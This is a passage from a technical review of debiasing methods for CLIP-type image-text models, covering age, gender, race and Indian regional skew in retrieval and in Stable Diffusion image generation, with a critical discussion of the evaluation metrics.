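Age corrections transferred between the two face collections, FairFace and UTKFace, in three of the four cases. When the averages came from FairFace, skew fell by a larger percentage on UTKFace than on FairFace. On FACET, MaxSkew stayed at about 0.74 every time.

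Han and colleagues suggest that gender is visible in the face, hair and clothes, while age depends on fine facial detail that distance, low resolution and obstructions can hide. This is plausible for FACET's photographs, but it applies only to methods that judge age from the image. Calibrated projection uses only text, and it lowered age skew on FACET from 0.744 to 0.635 in ViT-B/16. However, it raised age skew on FairFace in the same model, so it is hardly the better choice overall.

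RG-TTA balances the best 1,024 images, and MaxSkew then counts the best 1,000, so the test measures almost exactly what the method optimises. The results are worse on NDKL, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. On UTKFace with averages from the same collection, ViT-B/16's age MaxSkew fell by 64%, but its NDKL only fell from 0.229 to 0.226. In ViT-B/32, NDKL for age rose from 0.253 to 0.283. NDKL for race also rose in ViT-B/32, from 0.213 to 0.281, even though MaxSkew halved from 0.698 to 0.351. The researchers tested race only on UTKFace, so there is no evidence on whether the race correction works on other data.

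RG-TTA raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3% to 70.4%, but most of the gain comes from ViT-L/14, the larger and more accurate model that computes the reward for matching. When Han and colleagues used ViT-B/16 to compute its own reward, accuracy was 68.7% and gender skew fell just as much.

The selective step matters, because applying the balancing reward to every query lowered ImageNet accuracy to 54.0%. The step switched the correction on for 99.9% of UTKFace queries and 0.1% of ImageNet queries, but this was an easy test, since it only required telling searches for people from searches for objects. It doesn't show whether the method would leave a request for "a female doctor" uncorrected. RG-TTA takes 111 milliseconds for a query that needs no correction and 467 for one that does, compared with 4.5 for ordinary CLIP.

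### Correcting gender and measuring race

Operators often have gender labels but no race labels, so they would benefit if a correction for one attribute also helped with others. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this as part of a wide audit using So-B-IT (Social Bias Implications Taxonomy), their list of 374 words in ten categories, including occupation, crime, religion and appearance. For each word, they took the 100 closest FairFace portraits and computed the normalised entropy of the groups, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if every portrait shows the same group. Uneven splits can still score close to 1, as a 63–37 split between two genders scores 0.95.

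DebiasCLIP, a version of CLIP with Berg and colleagues' gender correction, had the least gender bias of the four models and the most racial bias. The gap between men and women narrowed mainly for White people. In the original CLIP, "ambitious" and "rich" were closer to East Asian faces than to White ones. In DebiasCLIP, these words were much more strongly associated with White people. The link between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern men was also stronger than in CLIP, while the link with Middle Eastern women was weaker, so the gender gap within that group grew.

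Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that correcting one attribute can significantly increase bias in others. Their comparison cannot establish this, because DebiasCLIP uses ViT-B/16 and the original CLIP in the audit used ViT-B/32, so some of the difference may have existed before the correction. Berg and colleagues compared the same model before and after debiasing and found that their gender tokens lowered racial skew. The projection tests on CelebA provide stronger evidence of harmful side effects, since removing race from one model's embeddings raised its gender bias. However, in the unit-switching experiments with DeBiasLens, bias in the other attributes mostly fell.

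The audit shows that a model with a successful gender correction can still have severe racial bias. Gender bias was greatest for occupations, and racial bias was greatest for words about religion, politics and education. Most debiasing papers test for racial bias with adjectives such as "good" or "criminal", which would miss much of it.

Correcting several attributes at once is the obvious alternative. Zhang and colleagues trained one joint correction for gender, race and age together, and compared it with three separate ones on FairFace. These are the NDKL scores for ViT-B/16:

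| Attribute | Original | Separate corrections | One correction for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| Race | 0.182 | 0.125 | 0.142 |
| Age | 0.433 | 0.294 | 0.425 |

The combined correction kept most of the improvement for gender and race but almost none of it for age. An operator who saw only an average over the three attributes could easily miss the loss for age.

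### Groups that standard labels merge

A correction can also balance the labelled groups but leave large differences within them. FairFace has one category for Indian people, who make up more than a sixth of the world's population. To examine that category, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,200 portraits for *IndicFairFace*, with 100 men and 100 women from each of India's 28 states and 8 union territories. They used half of the images for testing, and searched that half with CLIP and several similar models, using phrases such as "Indian person".

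In three families of models, five states and territories (Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and Gujarat) together supplied 45% to 50% of the top 500 results, compared with 14% if every state and territory had an equal share. Several north-eastern states, including Nagaland and Mizoram, supplied one to three faces each, when an equal share would be 14 faces. A standard test of racial bias would not detect this imbalance. If a seventh of the results for "a smart person" were Indian, race would look balanced even if all those faces came from Rajasthan.

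The test pool has the same number of faces from every state, so the uneven results show that the models treat some Indian faces as more typical than others. It is less clear whether every state should get an equal share of the results. Uttar Pradesh has about a sixth of India's population and Nagaland less than 0.2%, so one Nagaland face in 500 would match the population. Place of birth is also an imprecise label for appearance. For regions with few suitable images, the researchers added image-search results for queries such as "Mizoram man face" and filled the remaining gaps with altered copies of existing portraits.

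Mohsin and colleagues then removed the directions that distinguish the states, using the same repeated-classifier technique as SPD but with a limit on how far each embedding can move. The variance between states in average similarity to the query fell by about 37%. The leading states' shares fell from 7–10% each to 5–7%, and the rarest states rose from under 0.5% to 2–3%, close to the 2.8% that an equal split would give. Accuracy on standard classification tests hardly changed. The correction worked for 36 groups, many more than in most tests of this kind. However, the researchers fitted and tested it on images from the same collection.

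A second experiment is less convincing because it tested only Indian faces. The models had to label faces from 11 under-represented states as "Indian candidate" or "foreign candidate". Before correction, CLIP's ViT-B/32 labelled only 22% of the people from Arunachal Pradesh as Indian. After correction, it labelled everyone from all 11 states correctly, but a model that answered "Indian" for any face, including a foreigner's, would also score 100% on this test.

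### Corrected text encoders in image generators

Image generation is a harder test of a text correction than search, because a generator has to accept any description and the embedding must hold enough detail to draw a picture. Chuang and colleagues therefore compute a single calibration matrix from pairs of training prompts and apply it to new descriptions.

Lian and colleagues compared four corrections in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses CLIP-type text embeddings. They generated 100 pictures for each of 34 occupations and had another model, BLIP-2, label the gender of the person in each. Their parity score for an occupation is

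$$\text{SP}=\sqrt{\left(p_{\text{men}}-\tfrac12\right)^2+\left(p_{\text{women}}-\tfrac12\right)^2}$$

where the *p* terms are the shares of pictures showing men and women. It is 0 for an even split and 0.71 if all the pictures show one gender. The average fell from 0.479 to between 0.396 and 0.415. The table converts the scores into the average share of the more common gender, which is easier to interpret. Three people labelled the pictures for the five most skewed occupations.

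| Correction | All 34 occupations | Five most skewed | Correct gender on request | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 91% | 75.4% | 32.8 |
| Projection alone | 78% | 70% | 53.4% | 19.7 |
| Calibrated projection | 79% | 71% | 56.6% | 20.7 |
| SFID | 79% | 71% | 67.2% | 22.6 |
| Partial removal | 78% | 70% | 74.6% | 24.2 |

All four methods reduced skew by about the same amount. The improvement was large for the five most skewed occupations, including doctor and CEO, but modest overall. If the human and machine labels agree, those five account for more than half of the average improvement, and the typical share for the other 29 fell only from about 83% to 79%.

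The methods differed much more when the description named a gender, as in "a photo of a male dentist". With projection alone, only 53.4% of the pictures showed the named gender. The descriptions all named the gender that the original generator already favoured for that occupation, so a result this close to half means the word "male" or "female" had almost no influence. Partial removal kept nearly all of the original accuracy, which fits its design of leaving part of the gender direction in place.

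These accuracy figures come from five prompts, which Lian and colleagues chose because the original generator's pictures matched these prompts worst. The figures are useful for comparing the methods, but they don't show how often Stable Diffusion normally gets a requested gender wrong. The test may also be unfair to the method of Chuang and colleagues, who leave out the projection in image generators and use only the calibration matrix.

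The CLIP score in the last column measures how well pictures for all 34 occupations match descriptions that name a gender. Even partial removal lowered it by a quarter, although that method hardly affected whether pictures showed the requested gender in the five prompts that people checked. The pictures probably matched their descriptions less well in other respects, such as the occupation or the setting.
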